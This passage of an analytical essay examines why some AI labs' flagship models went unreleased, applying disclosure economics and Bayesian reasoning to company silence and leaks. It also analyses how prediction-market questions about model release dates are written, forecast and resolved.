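| Scaling was temporarily uneconomic | GPT-4.5's price and short life; cheaper gains from post-training; 2026 flagships above the old top tier | No published sizes for those flagships; Meta could have released Behemoth without paying to serve it | Good |
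| Individual runs failed | Reported faults in Behemoth; one account of Claude 3.5 Opus | GPT-4.5 scored roughly on trend; a conflicting account of Claude 3.5 Opus; similar timing at several companies | Good for Behemoth, weak for the rest |

The evidence that scaling continued would be much stronger with even one reliable figure for the compute used to train a 2026 flagship. Without one, a sceptic can argue that Anthropic and OpenAI kept pretraining at about its 2025 scale, improved everything else, and charged more because the results were better. That argument fits both the scores and the prices. It fits less well with OpenAI charging 2.5 times as much for Astra as for another model it sold at the same time, since cheaper chips and better software should have helped both.

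The economic reading explains why companies disappointed with their models in 2024 might sell models of similar or larger size two years later, even if the scaling law did not change. Running models became cheaper, reasoning made each improvement in the underlying model more valuable, and customers began to give models tasks long enough to justify the price. The weakness of this reading is that it gives no date for the return to larger models, so several more years without that return would not have disproved it. Epoch AI's forecast was easier to disprove because it named GPT-6 as the likely turning point.

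If the failures were separate accidents, and each of the three companies had an independent 30 per cent chance of a bad run, all three would have one at the same time in only about 3 per cent of cases. The real coincidence is smaller than this suggests, because Google's disappointment rests on anonymous reports about a model the company never identified, and because reporters were looking for more cases once The Information had published the first. A common cause such as poor data or weak returns is still more likely than bugs to explain the timing, though Meta's own mistakes may also have made Behemoth's results worse.

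## What can be inferred from a company's silence?

Companies mostly gave no reasons for the missing AI models of 2024 and 2025, so outsiders could explain them in several ways. Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is, the buyer doesn't, and the seller says nothing. Their models predict when the buyer should treat silence as bad news and when it means very little.

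### The apple seller and the five grades

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the buyer knows that the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as they like but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying it held at least three. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, so the seller does best by telling them everything.

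Suppose a company has trained a model of grade 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. Customers pay more the higher the grade they expect, and the company can prove the true grade at no cost. If companies stayed silent whatever their grade, customers would expect the average, which is 3. A company with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by proving its grade, which would lower the average grade of the companies still silent.

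| Step | Grades still silent | Grade customers expect from silence | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) found the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any data the salesman withholds are very unfavourable. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something.

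### When there may be nothing to reveal

Buyers of AI models often can't tell whether a company is holding anything back. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change their firm's future earnings. Smith's Stanford University lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain the best-known version of Dye's answer. Investors don't know whether a manager has learned anything, and a manager who has learned nothing can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from managers with no news.

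In the five-grade example, let p be the chance that the company has nothing to reveal, and s the share of grades that companies choose to withhold. The grade customers should expect from silence is then:

[p × average of all grades + (1 − p) × s × average of withheld grades] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × s]

If p is 50 per cent and companies withhold grades 1 and 2, the expected grade of a silent company is (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 2.57. A company with a 2 does better by staying silent and a company with a 3 does better by disclosing its grade, so no company gains by changing its behaviour.

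| Chance that there is nothing to reveal | Grades withheld | Grade customers expect from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| 90% | 1 and 2 | 2.94 |

If outsiders know that a company has a finished model, they can infer from its silence that the results are probably very poor, but they can infer little if they think it probably has no finished model. In Dye's model of disclosure, a company with an average or better result always reveals it.

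An announcement or a leak therefore makes the silence that follows a worse sign. If a leak that a model has finished training lowers p from 50 to 10 per cent, the expected grade falls from 2.57 to 1.71, and a company with a grade 2 model now does better by disclosing it. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye showed that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to find out whether it has received information. Anthropic's silence about Claude 3.5 Opus, which it had promised, was thus a worse sign than silence about a model nobody had heard of.

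*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) presents a model in which uncertainty about what the sender knows rules out full disclosure.

### When speaking is costly

Companies may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, an idea that Smith's notes trace to Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model and an earlier one by Boyan Jovanovic. Suppose that proving a model's grade costs a company the equivalent of 1.2 grades. If customers expect only grades 1 and 2 to stay silent, they value a silent company's model at 1.5. A company with a grade 3 model nets 1.8 by disclosing its grade, so it does. But if customers expect grade 3 to stay silent too, they value a silent company's model at 2, and the same company does better by saying nothing.

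Both sets of expectations are self-fulfilling, so what outsiders can infer from silence depends partly on an industry's habits. Smith proves that every firm does at least as well when the industry's habit is to say less. AI companies that usually say little therefore have no obvious reason to start explaining themselves.

If disclosing a result lowered a company's payoff by more than two grades, even a company with a 5 could do better by staying silent along with everyone else. Losses from disclosure can therefore lead companies to hide good results, whereas uncertainty about whether a company has anything to reveal, as in Dye's model, cannot.

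The main drawback of disclosure for an AI company is probably that it helps rivals. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the value of the firm's future cash flows. According to Smith, the crucial question is whether a firm's good news is also good news for its competitors. News that a company has an excellent model may discourage them, while news that a tenfold increase in training compute paid off gives them a reason to try the same thing. A company might therefore advertise its products and keep quiet about the training run behind them. An account of a failed run can also help rivals by saving them from repeating the mistake.

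### How people read silence in an experiment

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested Grossman's and Milgrom's theory with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to share it with a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts they would reveal both. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

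Senders who withheld more tended to expect different behaviour from receivers than those who withheld less, and their expectations were accurate on average. They probably stayed silent partly because they knew it would work. In the five-grade example, if customers treat silence as a 2.5, companies with models graded 1 and 2 stay silent. Those models average 1.5, so customers overestimate them by a full grade on average.

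Forecasters rarely get feedback that would correct this mistake. Anthropic has never published scores for Claude 3.5 Opus, so nobody who guessed its quality in 2024 has found out whether they were right. But people who follow AI don't necessarily err in the same direction as the receivers in the game. In late 2024 they had leaks to go on as well as silence, and some of them concluded too quickly that progress was about to slow.

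### Which assumptions fit AI companies?

The unravelling argument fits best after a company has released a model. Customers can then run tests themselves, and they know which scores the company usually publishes. If a launch post leaves out a coding test that the company reported for its last three models, the most likely reason is a poor score. This resembles Milgrom's example of a salesman whose buyer can see that a piece of data is missing.

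Most of the conditions don't hold for an unreleased model. Outsiders can't check its scores, and in Grossman's model buyers treat a claim without a guarantee as no claim at all. Disregarding benchmark results in this way is harsh when the AI model is still in training, as with Behemoth, because a company that expects to release it soon has some reason to be accurate. But it is a sound starting point if the model never appears.

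Whether outsiders know that there is something to reveal depends on the AI model's history. Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at unpredictable times, better than it suits earnings forecasts, because a firm must know something about its own earnings. An unannounced training run is like a drug trial, but a company that has promised a model for a certain year is more like a firm asked about earnings once that year is nearly over. Smith adds that a drug company with a secure monopoly loses little by talking, whereas the leading AI companies have close rivals.

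The apple seller sells the box whatever they say about it, but an AI company can hold back one model and sell another. Its silence damages its reputation and perhaps lowers its valuation, but doesn't reduce revenue from the product it is already selling. Releasing the model would also show how good it is, so a company with a weak model has an extra reason to hold it back.

Grossman assumed the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to give the seller the strongest possible reason to conceal information. AI companies, however, deal with the same developers and investors for years. Smith points out that real managers disclose bad news more often than these economic models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. Both motives should be stronger for a company that sells shares to the public.

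Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) noted in a draft paper that most economic models of voluntary disclosure involve a single fact at a single time, whereas real firms learn several things over a long period. An AI model that disappoints its developer in October may be better in February after more post-training, so a company may be silent only because it is waiting for a better result.

When a company promises a model and then stops mentioning it, outsiders can reasonably conclude that something went worse than planned. Silence alone doesn't show that the model was poor, so they need other evidence to tell what went wrong.

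### Five explanations and their traces

A finished model may be unavailable to the public for five main reasons. These can overlap. For example, a company may use a model internally because it costs too much to sell. For each reason, the question is whether the company would have released the model if that reason had not applied.

| Explanation | Public traces it should leave | Evidence against it |
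|---|---|---|
| Capability shortfall | A promised date disappears; the release slips more than once; the company replaces the leaders of its training team; the next model has a different design and is no larger | The company soon trains a larger model of the same design |
| Too costly to sell | A preview with a high price or tight usage limits; a cheaper model from the same company scores nearly as well; a large model goes on sale again when chips are cheaper | The company publishes its models' weights and doesn't have to serve them |
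| Kept for internal use | Mentions in risk reports; smaller models improve unusually fast; staff describe using it | The company's most demanding internal work runs on released models |
| Superseded or renamed | A successor appears within months, with the same code name, size or training-data cutoff | A long gap without a new model |
| Held for safety or legal reasons | A public statement; access for selected organisations; new safeguards; court filings or government orders | The same model later appears unchanged, without explanation |

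Page edits are the easiest traces to find, because internet archives keep old copies of websites. They are also the least informative, because a company is likely to remove a date whether the model is weak, expensive, in internal use or about to be renamed. An edit that replaces one name with another is more useful, because it points to a successor.

Prices exist only for models that the company sold at least briefly. A preview label is a related clue. Grossman also found that when a product's quality is too hard to verify, the seller can instead offer a warranty against a visible event, such as a car breaking down. Buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A promise to keep a model available for a year works somewhat like a warranty, and a company that sells a model only as a preview is withholding that promise. But Grossman's result requires the event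 to depend only on quality, and a company may also withdraw a good model because it is short of chips. A preview label is therefore evidence of high serving costs as well as doubts about quality.

Staff changes are informative only if they are unusual. People leave AI companies all the time, so one researcher's departure is consistent with every explanation. Replacing the whole leadership of a training team soon after a missed release is much rarer, but even then the reorganisation may have caused the cancellation, as it partly did with Behemoth.

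If a company trains a much larger successor of the same design within a year or so, that suggests it was satisfied with what the earlier run taught it about scaling, so a capability shortfall is a less likely explanation. A smaller successor could follow either a disappointing run or an expensive one, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. Outsiders usually have to guess the successor's size.

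A company can gain some credit by announcing that it is holding back a model for safety reasons, but its lawyers may advise it to say nothing about a copyright claim or a contract dispute. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against a safety explanation than against a legal one.

### A worked update

Suppose a company promises a large model by the end of the year. It then removes the date from its website without giving a reason, and a few months later its mid-sized model improves at the same price. For each explanation, the table first gives a probability before any of these events were known, then the chance of seeing all of them if that explanation were true. All the starting figures are invented.

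| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of these traces | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shortfall | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 26% |
| Too costly to sell | 35% | 0.6 | 0.210 | 44% |
| Kept for internal use | 15% | 0.6 | 0.090 | 19% |
| Superseded or renamed | 15% | 0.3 | 0.045 | 9% |
| Safety or legal reasons | 10% | 0.1 | 0.010 | 2% |

Each product is the first number times the second. The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

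The traces make a safety or legal reason much less likely, because the company would usually have said something, and they make a successor less likely, because none appeared. They hardly change the probability of a capability shortfall, because they have a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the model fell short and, averaged over the other four explanations, a 47 per cent chance if it didn't. A forecaster who initially gave a shortfall a 45 per cent probability would raise it to 46 per cent. The traces also don't help distinguish a model that costs too much to sell from one the company keeps for itself, because they are equally likely in both cases.

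The starting probabilities therefore matter a great deal, and there is no good source for them. The nine cases described earlier are too few and are not a random sample. For a model from late 2026, a forecaster should probably start with more than 10 per cent for safety or legal reasons, since several companies had held models back for safety by then.

The chance in the third column has to cover all the traces together. A company that removes a date and declines to explain why has usually made one decision, so multiplying separate chances for the two traces would count that decision twice.

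A further observation helps only if it is much more likely under some explanations than others. The next table starts from the 26 per cent probability of a capability shortfall and assumes the observation is equally likely under each of the four alternatives. These figures are also invented.

| Further observation | Chance if the model fell short | Chance otherwise | Probability of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
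| Outside evaluators find the model's error well above the company's prediction, on clean data | 50% | 2% | 90% |
| The company replaces the leaders of its training team within three months | 40% | 5% | 74% |
| An anonymous insider says the model fell short | 30% | 10% | 51% |
| The company keeps the same leaders | 60% | 95% | 18% |
| The company trains a larger model of the same design within a year | 20% | 40% | 15% |

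Evaluators could nearly settle whether a model fell short, but the company would have to show them its training records. A reorganisation is the strongest evidence of a shortfall that outsiders can see without the company's help. It is one reason to be more confident that Behemoth fell short than that Claude 3.5 Opus did.

### How much is a leak worth?

A leak supports its claim to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. The table assumes a 10 per cent chance that an insider reports a shortfall when there wasn't one, because a large project always has some disappointed people, and satisfied people have less reason to call a reporter. The figure might be higher for a large or quarrelsome company. At 20 per cent, the leak would raise the probability of a shortfall only to 35 per cent.

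A leak's reliability also depends on what the person was in a position to know. Someone who manages a cluster of chips may know when a training run stopped but not how the model scored. Someone who runs evaluations may know the scores but not the cost of serving the model, or why executives cancelled it. Leaks about whether a project exists are therefore more reliable than leaks about why it ended. In October 2024, for instance, The Verge correctly reported that OpenAI had a model called Orion, but was wrong about its release date by about two months.

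A forecaster should also write down when an insider saw the result and what they compared it with. Someone who says a model "fell short" may mean that it performed worse than the company's scaling law predicted, was too expensive, or lost to a competitor. Motive matters too, so a flattering leak about a secret model deserves more suspicion while its developer is raising money.

A company's reply to a leak can be as informative as the leak. A refusal to comment adds nothing if the company declines to comment on every rumour, but a narrow denial can be revealing. Grossman's buyer, seeing a box labelled "at least six apples", would assume it held exactly six, because the seller would have claimed more if it could. Similarly, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had no plans to release a model code-named Orion that year, when a stronger denial would have been that no such model existed. The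 choice of the weaker statement suggested that the model was real. This reasoning isn't conclusive, because press officers often answer only the question they were asked.

The most common mistake is to count one source several times. In the table, an insider's claim raises the probability of a shortfall from 26 to 51 per cent. If a second outlet publishes the same claim and a forecaster treats it as independent evidence, their estimate rises to 76 per cent. If the second outlet only repeated the first, the estimate should stay at 51 per cent.

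Often nobody can tell whether a second outlet has its own source or is repeating the first. Suppose the two are equally likely, and outlets repeat a story like this 30 per cent of the time, whether or not it is true. The second report then has a 30 per cent chance of appearing if the model fell short and a 20 per cent chance if it didn't, so its appearance raises the probability that the model fell short to 61 per cent.

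It helps to count the people behind each claim rather than the articles that repeat it. Only one of Bloomberg's two sources said that Claude 3.5 Opus performed worse than it should have, and the news sites and newsletters that summarised the report added no new sources. Even two outlets that did their own reporting may have spoken to the same employee, and neither would reveal this.

Details can help trace a claim to its origin. Two reports are more likely to be independent if they appear weeks apart and each contains facts the other lacks, as the *Journal*'s and the *Times*' reports on Behemoth did. A shared mistake suggests a common source. If a later account of the GPT-4 rounding bug repeats Dwarkesh Patel's mistaken figure of 1,024 for the point at which the total gets stuck, its writer probably took the story from him, even if the article credits "people familiar with the matter".

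## How should questions about release dates be written and forecast?

Nobody can check a forecast about a missing model unless a question defines what would make it right. Several websites publish such questions. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. On Manifold (mostly play money) and on Polymarket and Kalshi (real money), people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 17 cents, traders in effect give the event a 17 per cent chance.

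### What forecasters expected

Forecasters were at one point too hopeful about Claude 3.5 Opus. In Metaculus' *Will Claude 3.5 Opus be released before October 1, 2024?*, 31 people together gave a probability of 69.4 per cent, and the question resolved No. Anthropic had promised on 20 June to release the model later that year. If the company was certain to keep its promise and equally likely to do so on any remaining day of the year, the chance of a release before October was 53 per cent on the day of the announcement (102 days out of 194), and it fell with each day that passed without a release. The forecasters were in effect betting that Anthropic would release the model early in that period.

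Metaculus' *When will Claude 3.5 Opus be released?* (2024) opened on 21 August, and its 29 forecasters put 81.5 per cent of the probability on dates after 1 January 2025. The model had not been released by then. Because the question had a deadline, it could be resolved even though Anthropic never announced a cancellation. But the official result, "above upper bound", would have been the same if the model had shipped in January.

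Forecasts for GPT-5 were better, at least in the last few months. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* belongs to a series of questions with the same rules and a different deadline each month. Those with deadlines from February 2024 to April 2025 all resolved No. The difference between two neighbouring prices is the probability that traders gave to the month in between. These are the prices from April 2025:

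| Released before | Price | Implied chance of release in the preceding month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1% | 1% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 9% |
| July 2025 | 31% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 46% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 70% | 24% |
| October 2025 | 84% | 14% |
| November 2025 | 90% | 6% |

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. By July, traders in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5* gave August a 51 per cent chance. On Metaculus, the final community forecast was 14 August for *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) and 12 August for *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024). Final forecasts don't show how accurate forecasts were a year earlier.

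Prices can also move the wrong way shortly before a release. According to Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?*, the Polymarket price fell 23.5 cents in a week to 17 cents about six weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and was at 100 cents after the launch. According to Manifold's *Was sonnet 5 meant to be released instead of Opus 4.6?* (2026), prediction markets in early 2026 gave Claude Sonnet 5 about an 80 per cent chance of release, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 instead.

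Some traders may know more than the public. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported that, in the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet on a new model by 13 December, and four of them made over $13,000 in total. A sudden, unexplained price rise is therefore similar to an anonymous leak. But traders can also be poorly informed. On a Manifold question about the next Claude flagship, three Claude Opus 4.6 agents endorsed a price of 71 per cent, and another user had to tell them that Anthropic had not skipped Claude 4.

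### What breaks a question

**The company uses another name.** On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-tier model for the general public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026), but kept the model named Mythos 5 for selected partners. Polymarket's rules, as copied by the tracking site Struct, accept any model that Anthropic officially describes as "Mythos-class", and shares in a release by 9 June went to 100 per cent. Kalshi's contract required the name Mythos. Its price for a release before 1 August fell from 92 to 10 per cent that day, according to Octagon's automated analysis, *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* (2026). Some Kalshi traders who had correctly forecast the launch lost money because of the name, and complained that the distinction was semantic.

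Rules that count only a model with a specific name can also miss a change of strategy. In Manifold's *When will Meta release Llama 5?*, the creator ruled that a model with a different name, such as "NewShinyModel", would not count. Meta's next major release was Muse Spark, so the question does not measure whether Meta released a new flagship.

A question can instead accept any successor. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) would have counted a successor to GPT-4 under any name, but not an update such as GPT-4.5. However, OpenAI had apparently meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, so the outcome still depends on what the company chooses to call an update.

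**Another model takes the expected name.** GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a question about GPT-5's release would have resolved Yes without the big increase in scale that a forecaster might have expected from the name. Anthropic gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet to two models released four months apart, so anyone writing a question about "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would have had to specify which one.

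**Question rules differ on whether a preview or restricted release counts.** Polymarket's rules for GPT-5, in Struct's copy, count an open beta or a waitlist that anyone can join, but not a closed beta. Kalshi's Claude 5 contract accepts a release limited to a high-cost subscription, according to Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?*. Manifold's question about the model "expected to be called GPT-5" required it to be free or available at a reasonable cost, such as a Plus subscription. Plus subscribers got GPT-4.5 later than Pro subscribers, so under rules like these its release date would depend on the platform.

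A model released as a preview can also launch a second time, when it becomes generally available. A Polymarket question about the next Gemini model, reproduced by Orrery, does not count moving an existing preview to general availability.

**Only some users get the model.** The Manifold GPT-5 series has the most careful rule for this. Anyone willing to pay must be able to use the model in at least four of nine named countries. If the company restricts access, for example because it is short of computing capacity, most existing paying accounts must have the model by the deadline. Even this rule is ambiguous for a launch like GPT-4.5's. Anyone could buy a Pro subscription, which suggests Yes, but OpenAI was short of chips and made Plus subscribers wait, which suggests No.

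The same problem can arise after a release. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, Polymarket needed a new question on when US customers would regain access (reproduced in Struct, 2026). On 1 July, the day Anthropic restored the model, a similar question was priced at 99 cents, up 75 cents in a day (Orrery, 2026).

**The company never announces a cancellation.** Manifold's *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5?* depended on a public leaderboard ranked by users' votes, but Claude 3.5 Opus never appeared on it. The question's creator ruled that Opus 4 didn't count and said the question would probably resolve as N/A, which cancels the trades. A trader argued that it should resolve No because even the best Opus 4 model scored lower than GPT-5, 1421 to 1432. Under N/A, anyone who bought No shares because they expected Anthropic to cancel the model would gain nothing, despite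 being right.

Metaculus had a similar difficulty with GPT-4. Barnett's (2021) *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* had a community forecast of August 2022 and resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2023, more than two months before OpenAI released the model. Manifold's *In which quarter will Claude 4 be released?* avoided this by defaulting to the last period on its list if Anthropic dropped its numbering and it was unclear which model was "Claude 4 in spirit". One of its traders also pointed out that if 3.5 Opus were cancelled, Claude 4 would be the next model and might come sooner.

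**The rules contain mistakes or leave the timing open.** Accrue's *Grok 5 released by...?*, a copy of Polymarket's rules, requires xAI's model to be announced "by Anthropic". Under Solflare's copy of the Kalshi contract, OpenAI will verify the release of Anthropic's Claude 5. These errors are probably left over from earlier questions, and no sensible judge would enforce them. Dates cause more trouble. Anthropic quietly postponed the retirement of its two Claude 3.5 Sonnet models by a week, so a question about the original date resolved No, while Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.6 retired on newly postponed date* (2025) resolved Yes.

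A company may also act before a deadline and disclose it afterwards. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a student who lost $35,000 this way. A company revealed on 1 June that it had sold bitcoin in the last week of May, and Polymarket then clarified that the news had come too late for a question ending on 31 May. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote to decide it. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports that at least one voter had money on the outcome in nearly one in five disputes over a year. Only 0.2 per cent of contracts reach such a vote, but questions about renamed or partly released models might.

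### A repaired question

Manifold's *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?* (2025) is better than most because it names the official download channels and rules out leaks. The question dates from early September 2025. Its four traders gave 5 per cent to the rest of 2025, 15 per cent to January to April 2026, 18 per cent to May to August 2026, and 62 per cent to "After 2026-09-01". No option covers a model that is never released, so the 62 per cent combines late release with cancellation. The options also omit 1 September 2026.

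A corrected version of the question would be "What will Meta have done with Llama 4 Behemoth by the end of 31 August 2026, US Eastern time?" It would keep the three dated periods and replace the last option with "limited access only" and "no release".

| Case | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meta renames the model | Counts if Meta's documentation clearly identifies it as the Llama 4 teacher | The same, but Meta must identify it within 30 days of the deadline; otherwise it does not count |
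| Meta offers only an API or a partner preview | Does not count | "Limited access only" |
| Meta gives the name to a different model | Any official Behemoth checkpoint counts | Counts only if Meta lists at least 1.5 trillion total parameters |
| Meta lets only some users download it | Unclear, apart from accepting a licence | Counts if any adult in the United States and three other named countries can download it; otherwise "limited access only" |
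| Meta says nothing | Falls under "After 2026-09-01" | "No release" |
| Meta releases it, then removes it | Not covered | The date of the first release stands |

The threshold is 1.5 trillion parameters, below the nearly two trillion Meta announced, to allow for small changes in the model. The repaired question should also state that the date of the event counts, not the date of the disclosure, and allow 30 days for evidence to appear. The question would have resolved as "no release" even if Meta never commented.

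### Will an overdue model ever ship?

Dated questions still don't say what a forecaster should believe once a deadline has passed. Take 100 models that have missed their dates, of which 60 will eventually ship. If half of those ship within three months, and the release rate stays constant, 30 are still to come after three months, 15 after six and about 7.5 after nine. The 40 that will never ship are all still missing. After nine months of silence, the chance that a missing model will ship is therefore 7.5 ÷ 47.5, or about 16 per cent. In general:

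chance it ever ships = p × S(t) ÷ [p × S(t) + 1 − p]

Here p is the share of overdue models that eventually ship, and S(t) is the share of those still unreleased after t months. If the release rate is constant and the median slip is three months, S(t) = (1/2)^(t/3).

| Months overdue | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 43% | 67% | 90% |
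| 6 | 14% | 27% | 50% | 83% |
| 9 | 8% | 16% | 33% | 70% |
| 12 | 4% | 9% | 20% | 54% |

The choice of p matters a lot. It should be the share of models eventually released among those that have already missed their dates, which is lower than the share among all announced models. If companies announce 100 models, release 70 on time and 25 late, and never release 5, then 95 per cent ship but p is 25 ÷ 30, or 83 per cent. The nine cases described earlier include three late releases and five models that never came out, which would give p = 0.38. That is probably too low, because short delays attract little attention and so rarely make it into such a list. A value of 0.6 is a guess between 0.38 and 0.83.

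A missed date may also be deliberate. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) studies "vaporware", products that companies announce and then release very late or not at all. It argues that some software companies deliberately announce products too early to discourage competitors, and finds evidence from the industry consistent with this. If AI companies do the same, a forecaster should use a lower p or a longer slip for announcements made when the company had a rival to discourage.

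The length of a typical slip matters about as much as p. With p = 0.6 and nine months of silence, the chance that the model will still be released is 6 per cent if the median slip is two months and 35 per cent if it is six months. The late releases counted earlier all slipped by about three months or less, but that list can't include delayed models that have yet to ship, so the true median is probably longer than the list suggests.

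To estimate the chance that a model ships by a deadline, the forecaster multiplies the chance that it ever ships by the share of remaining releases that should occur in time. A model nine months overdue has a 16 per cent chance of ever shipping, and half of the remaining releases should occur in the next three months, so its chance of release in that period is 8 per cent.

Behemoth provides a rough check on the formula. At the start of September 2025 it was about two months past the June target reported in the press. With p = 0.6, the formula gives it a 49 per cent chance of ever shipping and a 46 per cent chance of shipping within a year. Manifold's traders gave 38 per cent for the same period. They may have allowed for the *New York Times* report that Meta's teams had stopped testing the model. However, there were only four traders, with tiny stakes, so their estimate is weak evidence.

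The formula uses only the passage of time, so other evidence should override it. Claude 3.5 Opus was nearly five months overdue when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, and its chance of release under the formula was still about one in three. After that launch, the actual chance was close to zero. New evidence can also raise the chance, as when Altman mentioned o3 again.

### Released models and trained models

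Forecasters who care about the pace of AI often want to know how large a model someone has trained, but the questions they can answer are usually about released models. Metaculus has a question on when a company will release a model trained with ten thousand times GPT-4's compute. In September 2025, H559's question listed the community forecast for it as May 2029. The forecast for a companion question, on when the public could download such a model, was May 2028. A downloadable model is also a released one, so the second date can't be earlier than the first. The questions had only 21 and 11 forecasters, who were probably not all the same people.

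Even a consistent forecast about a model's release doesn't show how likely the model is to be trained. Suppose two forecasters each give a 30 per cent chance that a company will release a model of a certain size by the end of 2028. One thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company will train it and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that it will release it in time. The other puts the chance of training at 33 per cent and the chance of release in time, if it is trained, at 90 per cent.

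| | Chance of training | Chance of release if trained | Chance of release | Chance that someone trained it, if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 60% | 30% | 29% |
| Second forecaster | 33% | 90% | 30% | 5% |

Two forecasters who gave the same probability for different reasons would get the same score if the question resolved No, but would draw very different conclusions about what the companies had done. The largest model trained is at least as large as the largest one released, and the gap widens if companies keep their biggest models in-house to train smaller ones.

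A question about training would need one deadline for the training and a later one for the evidence, for example "Will a company have trained such a model by the end of 2027, according to evidence published by the end of 2029?" Acceptable evidence could include a share-sale filing, a risk report or an estimate by a named research group such as Epoch AI. Many models would still go unnoticed, so a No would mean only that no acceptable evidence had been published by the end of 2029. A forecaster can also ask separately whether a company will release any model it has acknowledged training, which would supply the number missing from the table.
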